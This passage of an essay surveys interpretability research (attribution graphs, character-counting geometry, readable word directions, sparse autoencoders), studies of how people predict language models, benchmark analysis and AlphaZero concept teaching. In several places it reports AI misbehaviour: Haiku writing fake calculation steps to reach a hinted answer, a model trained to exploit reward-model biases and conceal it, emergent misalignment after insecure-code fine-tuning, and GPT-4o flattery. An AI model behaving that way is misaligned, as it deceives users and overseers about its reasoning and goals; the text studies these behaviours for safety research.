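The resulting attribution graph can have millions of connections for a short prompt. Discarding the weak ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections still remain, so Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for following them.

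One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then the state's capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two steps.

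The graph describes the replacement model, and the original model might produce the same answer in another way. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues altered features in the original model after they had finished labeling and grouping them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

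This is stronger evidence than a failure alone would be, because the explanation predicts which wrong answer the model will give. Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiments is weaker evidence, because the way researchers apply the changes guarantees it. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effects on the model's output.

The researchers also found intermediate steps in less factual tasks. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, and altering them changed how the second line ended. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan the rhyme or the dictionary lacks features for some of the words.

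The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The graphs show what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. In a separate test on an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without any error nodes. Its most likely next word matched the original model's in 50% of cases, excluding the easiest predictions.

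### How a model decides to start a new line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a single skill of the same model in more depth. To predict text with a fixed line width, a model must predict where each line ends. This is harder than it sounds, because the model receives words and fragments of words as code numbers that don't show how many characters they contain. In one prompt, the lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has used 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, it needs ten characters, so it won't fit in the remaining eight.

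The researchers first used probes to look for the relevant quantities directly, but made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model represents the current character count separately from the line width. They made more progress with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these tracked the count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, which suggested that the features were approximating one continuous curve.

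When the researchers averaged the model's states for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the counts lie in order along a twisting curve. When considering only the count, a person can therefore replace thousands of activations with one number, the position along the curve.

The curve lets the model compare the character count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their entries and adding the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them. A full line of 50 characters would give 50 × 50 = 2,500, and a 60-character line with 18 characters still free would give 42 × 60 = 2,520, so the product would not show how full a line is. With curves, the head can rotate one curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The sum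 of the products is then highest when a line is almost full, whatever its width. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets can.

Finally, to decide whether the next word fits, the model represents the space left and the word's length along nearly orthogonal directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't. Mathematicians handle this kind of geometry well, and someone comfortable with rotations in six dimensions would have an advantage in finding it.

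Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the model's count with a different one inside the six dimensions, which changed where the model broke the line. They then used the account to look for a new kind of failure. They had noticed that the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in records of code changes, after which it might make sense to restart a line count. Putting "@@" into ordinary prose interfered with the heads and disrupted the line break. They tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large one were mostly associated with code, such as ">>" and "}}".

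Deep understanding includes being able to predict behaviour in new conditions, and these researchers understand most of this mechanism that well. They don't claim to understand all of it. For example, they didn't work out how the model estimates the width from several uneven lines, and they relied on features alone for the steps that involve the meaning of words.

The researchers also think that explaining the model through features alone is needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". Ten features and their interactions accurately describe how the model counts characters, but a single curve describes it more simply. Finding the curve took the researchers a lot of time, and it helped that they already knew what character counting is. They have no equally obvious variable to look for when a model judges whether an argument is fair.

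Some of this knowledge may carry over to other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a small network trained only to predict line breaks also forms a one-dimensional curve for counting characters. Removing the curve has no effect early in training, but does more and more harm as it takes shape.

### Reading 25 words from a model's state

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, offers a shorter description of a model's whole state. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the state at one layer would change each word's probability of appearing next or later in the text. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to remove effects specific to any one prompt. This gives each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary a direction. To read a state, they multiply it entry by entry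 with each direction, add the products and list the words with the highest totals.

Usually, no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the top words changed from "arithmetic" in early layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, though none of them appeared in the output.

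In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the reading before the model answered, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of word directions, which held only 6% or 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Replacing the word-direction part with another concept's moved the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

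These 25 words come close to being a coarse variable, because a person can take them in and they predict what the model will report much better than the rest of the state does. When researchers suppress these directions, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. Outsiders can try the method too, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

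But the words leave out most of what the model is doing. They never account for more than 10% of the variation in a state, and they cover only concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the list. It appeared only when they asked which part of speech came next. So a person who relied on the list would miss a fact the model was using.

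The words are also easy to overinterpret. Readings sometimes include "panic" or "fake", and a reader may feel that she understands the network because she knows what those words mean in English. Leavitt and Morcos's warning about attractive pictures applies here too. The experiments that exchange one direction for another are a better guide to what the network is doing than the words are.

### Thirty million features and about ten behaviours

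Haiku's dictionary had 30 million features, and Lindsey and colleagues traced roughly ten kinds of behaviour in detail. A person labelling one feature a minute, 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, would need 250 years to label every feature. That is a large project but a conceivable one, since the 99 physicists and their helpers put in at least 160 person-years. Labelling would give people a shallow understanding of a great many parts, but they would understand deeply only the few mechanisms somebody had studied.

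Mechanisms take longer to map because they involve combinations of features. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. Only around a hundred features are active at each position in a text, so a researcher who studies a single prompt has far fewer combinations to consider. But she learns only about that prompt, and different features may be active in the next one.

People can use processors they understand only shallowly because processors meet the four conditions that the System/360 suggested: a written contract, freedom to change what lies beneath it, rare and traceable failures, and somebody who understands each layer deeply. A map of features would need to meet the same conditions before specialists could safely rely on one another's parts.

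A feature's label summarises the passages somebody happened to read, and the feature may behave differently elsewhere. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas. The legal side didn't matter for naming the capital, but it might in another prompt, and a colleague who had only the label "Texas" would not expect that. AI Frontiers describes an older case in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in BERT. On a different collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

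When IBM's engineers redesigned an adder, they had to keep its results the same, but retraining a network may change what a feature does as well as how the network computes it. Even without retraining, the list of parts depends on researchers' choices, such as the size of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, but that features sometimes split. Three features covered counts of about 20 to 45, but one responded on lines of any width, another mainly on wide lines and the third mainly near the end of a line. Someone responsible for those counts might have one feature to look after in one dictionary and three in another. Character counts are unusually orderly, so other kinds of feature may be less stable.

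Failures are hard to trace for two reasons. The error nodes contain whatever the features miss, and if a mistake passes through them, nobody can assign it to a specific part. Components can also compensate for one another, which makes a model robust but harder to diagnose. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out in AI Frontiers that models often behave largely the same after researchers remove entire layers. Haiku, for example, arrives at "basketball" as Michael Jordan's sport partly through features specific to Jordan and partly through general features for naming a sport. If either path were enough alone, a researcher who blocked them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. She would have to test combinations of components, and even 20 components have more than a million combinations.

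Almost nobody deeply understands any of the parts of a large language model. Some researchers know in detail how one model counts characters, but most features have no expert. People can still use a model because developers test its behaviour, which provides evidence about the whole model but hardly any about its parts.

### The case against reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that this won't improve much and that researchers should scale the work down. Their main objection is the amount of compression required. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while interpretability, as they see it, aims for an explanation that a person can hold in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph. If such an explanation existed, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation would also omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous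 ones.

Like Lillicrap and Kording's objection about length, this counts against one person understanding a whole model but not against people dividing it up among themselves. Entanglement is the bigger obstacle and is largely why the four conditions fail for a language model. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining an AI system by divide and conquer doesn't show how the trained system works as a whole. Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, they recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy.

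Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record, listing methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and the explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help to detect requests with harmful intent. They trained detectors on some kinds of request and tested them on others, including requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect even on the new kinds. A detector using one dictionary feature couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 features did well on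 familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on vectors that the autoencoder had rebuilt. This probe also did worse on new kinds of request, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. They made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although they still found the features useful for spotting flaws in their data, such as formatting differences that gave the answer away. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such flaws about as well. In December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his DeepMind team had given up on complete reverse engineering in favour of work it could test against practical goals.

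These results are stronger evidence against current dictionaries than against the idea that networks have parts. Smith and colleagues say they don't know whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder failed to find it. They also doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists. The winning probe doesn't settle this, because it may combine many concepts in one direction. A safety engineer with only a shallow understanding of the model can use the probe to detect harmful intent well, but it doesn't help her find out what triggered a detection.

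Hendrycks and Hiscott would consider that enough for many purposes. They recommend starting from patterns across many neurons and using them, for example, to make a model more honest, without tracing how each pattern arises. This is reasonable, but their argument about unusual cases also applies to it. A single measure of honesty leaves out at least as much of the network as an attribution graph does, so people would have to test whether it still works in the situations where failure is most dangerous.

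Potts (2025) answers sceptics more generally in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and he thinks neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can run them under full control. Jonas and Kording's experiment suggests that complete access helps less than he implies. His reply to the complaint that analysis never leads to improvements is stronger. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image classifiers to find one that was then among the best.

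But Potts concedes that he can't name a case where interpretability has succeeded in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the mechanism. If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

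Researchers could also try to make networks that are easier to take apart. Olah notes that people can describe every operation of some small transformers that use only attention in terms of their inputs and outputs. Those transformers have no layers of neurons, but large models do. Designers might encourage one feature per neuron, but given superposition, a network with the same number of neurons would then probably have room for fewer features.

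The July 2026 workspace paper describes training that affects the readable part of a model more directly. Its researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without the interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readings. Removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement. The training changed what the readable part contained but did not make the other 90% any clearer.

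### AI systems as the specialists

If there are too many parts for people to study, AI systems could study some of them. Language models already label features by reading passages that activate a feature and proposing a description of it. Researchers can then test whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in other text. The test is fair because vague descriptions predict badly.

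Smith and colleagues warn that an average over all features can still be misleading. Suppose 90 features have excellent labels but are each active at only one position in a thousand, while ten others have useless labels and are each active at half of all positions. Then 90% of the labels are good, but the ten badly labelled features account for about 98% of the activity. Someone using the labels to interpret one position in a sentence would usually find about five active features, none with a good label. Smith and colleagues explore weighting each score by how often its feature is active.

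Good labels may also depend on experiments. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to new lines. They couldn't tell these features apart by reading more passages, only by testing them on text with controlled line widths. The researchers suspect that AI systems able to run such tests would produce better labels and speed up the work.

A model can also explain its own answer in words, but the explanation may be false. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that a person had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku wrote out its steps as if it were calculating, but in the attribution graph the intermediate value came from the hint. Features for 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written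 steps changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, Haiku's final answer was 8 whatever the hint was.

Anyone can test the model by changing the hint, without looking inside it. This test shows that the explanation is false, but it doesn't show where the value came from. The researchers needed the graph to find that out.

Besides labelling and explaining, an automated researcher would choose hypotheses, run experiments and report a mechanism. People could test it on a model deliberately trained to hide something. Marks and colleagues trained such a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format.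 One of the model's habits was to follow a poem with a verse about having written it. Suppressing features related to the biases cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

These researchers knew the model's hidden goal before they started. An automated researcher could start without knowing it, and people could then compare its report with the goal Marks and colleagues had planted. A match would be good evidence that the automated researcher can find planted goals like this one, though a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find.

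Trusting an AI specialist would be like trusting a colleague in some ways. People can't fully explain their own judgments either, so a physicist who trusts a camera specialist relies less on her explanations than on her record and on other specialists who could catch her mistakes. An AI system can also have a record, and other AI systems can check its work. But systems from the same developer with similar training data may make the same mistakes, and agreement between two copies of one model adds little evidence that they are right.

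The safest reports are those that people can test without trusting their source. If an AI system reports that certain features represent Texas, a person can swap them for California's and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". She can't do this for 30 million features, but she can check a random sample. If all 300 labels in a sample are right, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the whole set is wrong. That could still be 300,000 labels, and she wouldn't know which ones.

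## People predicting what a language model will do

Most people who rely on a language model never see its features or weights. They judge what it can do from the answers it has already given them. Someone who does this well has an intuition for the model's behaviour, even without knowing how it works inside.

### The human generalization function

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people have to generalise from a few. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change the estimate. For example, a participant might give the model a 60% chance on a question about metabolism, see it get a chemistry question wrong, and lower the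 estimate to 40%. The human generalization function is the rule that leads from the answer a participant saw to their new estimate.

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven tested knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and law, and the other 22 came from a collection designed to be hard for language models. When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimates. So the researchers trained BERT to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and asked about those more often.

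People changed their estimates consistently enough for a program to predict when they would. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A formula that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT predicted that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). If a model fails an easy question about colours, people expect less of it in chemistry, but they don't expect more if it answers correctly.

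### When a more capable model does worse

These habits make sense for judging people, since someone who can do hard mathematics can nearly always do easy mathematics. This pattern is less reliable in language models. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out who was playing where on a soccer team after several players had swapped positions, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second problem right.

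Such misjudgments can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all three and gives it equal amounts of each, so a third of its answers are wrong.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this problem, using BERT's predictions of people's estimates. If a person gives a model a 70% chance and it is right, she scores 0.7. If it is wrong, she scores 0.3 times a weight, which is larger when mistakes are costly. A weight of 1 suits somebody who would use the model whenever she was more than 50% sure of it, and a weight of 99 suits somebody who would have to be 99% sure. The researchers then divided each total by what a person with perfect foresight would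 have scored. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted most. A strong model gets most questions right, and people who see it succeed expect it to do better on every question, including the ones it will get wrong.

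The reversal is small, though. With a weight of 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so it roughly measures how much people doubted those answers. In the last column, people put the chance that a wrong answer was right at a little over 60%, for both Alpaca and GPT-4. The difference of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and may be partly due to chance. The score also doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong, so a cautious person might still meet fewer mistakes with GPT-4. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at predicting the failures of the strongest model than those of the weakest.

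All eight models are now old, and newer ones probably no longer make these particular mistakes, but their abilities are still uneven. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a 2025 finding of "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for any person who understood it. It might define a metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise one. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey over time, since people may also learn what to expect.

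### Expecting a model to choose as people do

Many requests, such as how much money to risk, have no correct answer, so predicting a model's response means predicting its preferences rather than its ability. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested whether people can do this. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine choices about money, such as how much to wager and how much to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

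| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction for the model | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered, out of 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens wagered, out of 200, at better odds | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On average, people predicted that the model would choose almost as people do. He and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the human choice and the model's choice the average prediction covered. In the giving task, the average prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human choice and 17.3 from the model's, so it covered 4.4 of the 21.7 tokens, or 20%. Across the nine decisions, the fraction was between 8% and 20%. These figures slightly overstate how well people predicted, because the formula ignores direction. In the first wager, people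 expected the model to be bolder than they were, but it was much more cautious, and the fraction was still 15%.

People also expected the model to share their tastes. A person who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that the model would give about 3.5 more. To check that people weren't just repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues included a giving task that participants had not done themselves. Generous people again predicted a more generous model, while people's willingness to gamble was only weakly related to their predictions.

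When another 300 people predicted what human participants would choose, they projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their predictions were much closer. They expected people to give away 23.9 tokens out of 100, and the real average was 20.1. Consulting your own preferences works fairly well for predicting people, because people resemble one another, but the same habit seems to lead to errors when predicting a model. He and colleagues also cite Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found similarly that people expect the tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for language models.

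The habit can even make a person's results worse when the model improves. Suppose her rough guesses are usually off by 10, and she believes a model's error is half its actual size. If the model is off by 22, she thinks it is off by 11 and keeps making her own guesses. If an update reduces the model's error to 18, she thinks it is 9 and relies on the model, so her error rises from 10 to 18. He and colleagues prove that this can happen to anyone who underestimates the difference between a model's choices and people's.

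In this experiment, GPT-4o answered without writing out any reasoning, and participants didn't know which model they were predicting. A newer model's choices might be closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto a model will outlast that gap, because if two people with different tastes each expect the same model to share theirs, they can't both be right.

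### Practice and explanations

People who used AI tools more often did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better, and projected their own tastes about as much. A chatbot answers within seconds, but its answers give users little feedback on their predictions. Few users write down what they expect before they read a reply, and often they can't tell whether the reply was correct. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that repeated use can't be relied on to remove people's misjudgments of what an AI system can do.

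Experience can also reinforce a mistake. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time AI saved them on simple tasks, and that using AI increased the overestimate.

Practice with explicit feedback helped people with a related skill, recognizing AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to pick the AI-written text from each pair they saw. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Some people without feedback were consistently wrong, apparently because they stuck to a bad strategy. The study tested recognition of existing text, so it doesn't show that feedback would help people predict what a model will do next.

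An experiment on prediction would also have to rule out easy ways of scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person can match that score by always predicting success. *Learning to Trust* (2026) avoided this by using an AI that was right exactly half the time. Participants used only the AI's stated confidence to judge whether each answer was correct, and got immediate feedback. They could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The same precaution would suit a test with more varied cues, such as the wording of the question.

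Instead of practising, a person could ask the model to explain itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They were right more than 80% of the time, with or without the explanation, when the follow-up changed an amount in the original question, but about half the time when another language model had written the follow-up.

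The gain in confidence is the more worrying result. These people became more confident after reading someone else's explanation, but their accuracy hardly improved. Rozenblit and Keil's participants, by contrast, lost confidence when they had to explain a zipper themselves.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. For every model tested, the model's own explanations helped predict how it would answer related questions. They helped more than explanations from an outside model, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that others lack. But language models made these predictions, and what helps a model predict may not help a person. In the study with 28 people, a language model given the same task agreed with their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

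### Experts and emergent misalignment

Researchers who train models have had more practice than ordinary users, and much of their feedback is objective. A 2025 result tested their judgment on something new. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or conversation, but the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, on average 20% of the time for a selected set of questions.

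Some people said afterwards that they had expected this result, but the researchers had asked people to predict it before they knew it, and those people did not expect it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described this "little survey" to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, cites the survey in calling the result highly unexpected, and *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* adds that the survey was pre-registered and its participants were experts.

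A single surprise doesn't measure how well experts predict in general. Researchers are more likely to publish surprising results than expected ones, so the published cases make experts look worse at prediction than they are. But the survey is evidence against a strong claim of intuition, because these experts knew how training works and still didn't predict how broadly training on a narrow task would change a model's behavior.

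*Emergent Misalignment is Easy* finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. This explanation came in hindsight, but knowing it could help someone make a better guess next time. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that this rule will often fail, because the effect depends on seemingly minor details of the training data. A few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the cause turned out to be largely the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and aligned again. An expert who had read the training data for its meaning would have missed the effect of answer length.

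Forecasting AI experiments seems to be hard for machines too. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. It was right 63.6% of the time. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes another system, which forecasts what kinds of misbehaviour a given set of training data will cause, and scores it on 426 combinations of model, data and behaviour. Human experts could practise on the same cases and get something close to the regular feedback that Kahneman and Klein say intuition needs.

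### Temperature and benchmark scores

People might predict better if they had less to keep track of. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, too many for anyone to follow. But someone who heats the air in a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin, a rise of 10%, can predict that the pressure will also rise by 10%. She needs only the temperature, which reflects the molecules' average energy of motion. Temperature is a good coarse variable for predicting pressure, though she can't use it to predict where any one molecule will go.

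Language models may have a coarse variable for ability. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and developers report dozens of benchmark scores for each new model. Suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70 on one benchmark and 40, 60 and 80 on another. One number per model is enough to work out both scores, because the second is always 10 more than the first. Real scores are less regular, so researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

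Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on a set of well-known benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the scores, the second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

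These components also predict results on other tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions. Within a family of models, the first component rises steadily as developers multiply the computing power used in training.

The curve explains why some skills seem to appear suddenly. In its simplest form, it gives the chance of success at ability *S* as 1/(1 + exp(−*S*)). If *S* rises from −4 to −2, the chance goes from 2% to 12%, which people may not notice on a small test. After two more steps of the same size, *S* is 2 and the chance is 88%. The success rate therefore seems to leap even when *S* rises steadily.

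*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, repeats the analysis on newer and harder tests. It uses scores from the 39 benchmarks that Epoch AI combines into a single index of capability. The first component accounts for only about half of the variation in these scores. The second is barely distinguishable from noise, but the models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. They are good at tasks that involve operating software and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. None of the remaining components stands out from noise.

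For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that gives the expected score of a model with a given index value. These curves provide a simple baseline for judging human predictions, like the formulas that predicted better than most of the experts in Meehl's review. Anyone who claims an intuition for what models can do should be able to predict their scores more accurately than the curves do.

### How far the comparison with temperature holds

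Benchmarks agree partly because of which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But some benchmarks include models released years apart, and a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. The benchmarks might agree much less on models released within a few months of one another, which are usually the ones people have to choose between.

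It is also unclear why one number works. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The two worlds would produce almost the same scores. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

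Temperature predicts pressure because of how molecules behave, regardless of what people want. If the index's predictive power instead depended on what developers chose to work on, it would predict performance only on those kinds of task. Anyone relying on it could find that it failed without warning on a kind of task developers had neglected.

The units of a capability index are also less meaningful than degrees. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in heat, whereas the steps on a capability index depend on its builders' assumptions, as with IQ. The index can show that one model is stronger than another, but it can't reliably show that this year's improvement was twice last year's.

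Temperature also describes the state of one gas at one moment, while the benchmark components describe differences between models. The components are little help in predicting how a particular model will respond to a particular prompt. Two models that each answer 90% of the questions correctly may fail on entirely different ones. And if every model makes the same strange mistake, the analysis can't detect it, because the mistake creates no difference between them.

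Rare failures are the hardest to see. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, but a model that has a million conversations a day will do it about 100 times daily. Even if the failure appeared once in the test, it would barely change the model's average score.

Researchers face the same problem when they measure bad behaviour with a single number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in models that further training had made misaligned. The overall rate gave a reasonable idea of how misaligned a model was, but someone who knew only that rate would not know which kinds of misbehaviour to watch for, because models with similar rates could misbehave in quite different ways. Some models with low rates had still changed a lot in one respect.

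## Chess grandmasters taught by a network

Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn something new from a network's internal states, because players can check any move against a program that plays better than they do. People who use language models seldom get such feedback on their predictions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, and teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

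AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates which side is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

### From good moves to a direction

Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept is a direction in AlphaZero's activations, as researchers often assume for features in language models. They searched two late layers, each with 16,384 activations. They started from AlphaZero's choices to avoid finding only concepts that people have already named.

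In any position, the search rates one continuation best. The researchers looked for a direction along which the network's state scores higher at each step of that continuation than at the same step of a worse one. Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and the state after the first step is (2, 5, 1) in the best continuation and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The direction (0, 1, 0) fits because it gives scores of 5 and 3. The direction (0, 0, −1) also fits, with −1 and −4. If the states after the next step are (4, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 3), the direction (0, 1, 0) still fits, with 6 and 2, but (0, 0, −1) no longer does because it gives −3 for both.

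Each comparison narrows the choice of direction, so the researchers added worse continuations that branched off later. Among the directions that fit all the comparisons, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They could also reverse the comparison to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

Once the researchers had a direction, they looked for other positions where it separated the best continuation from a worse one. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

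### Filtering for new and teachable concepts

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61% against the other.

The researchers also compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In one of the two layers, positions from the human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the human ones. This test doesn't show that an idea is new to people, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games.

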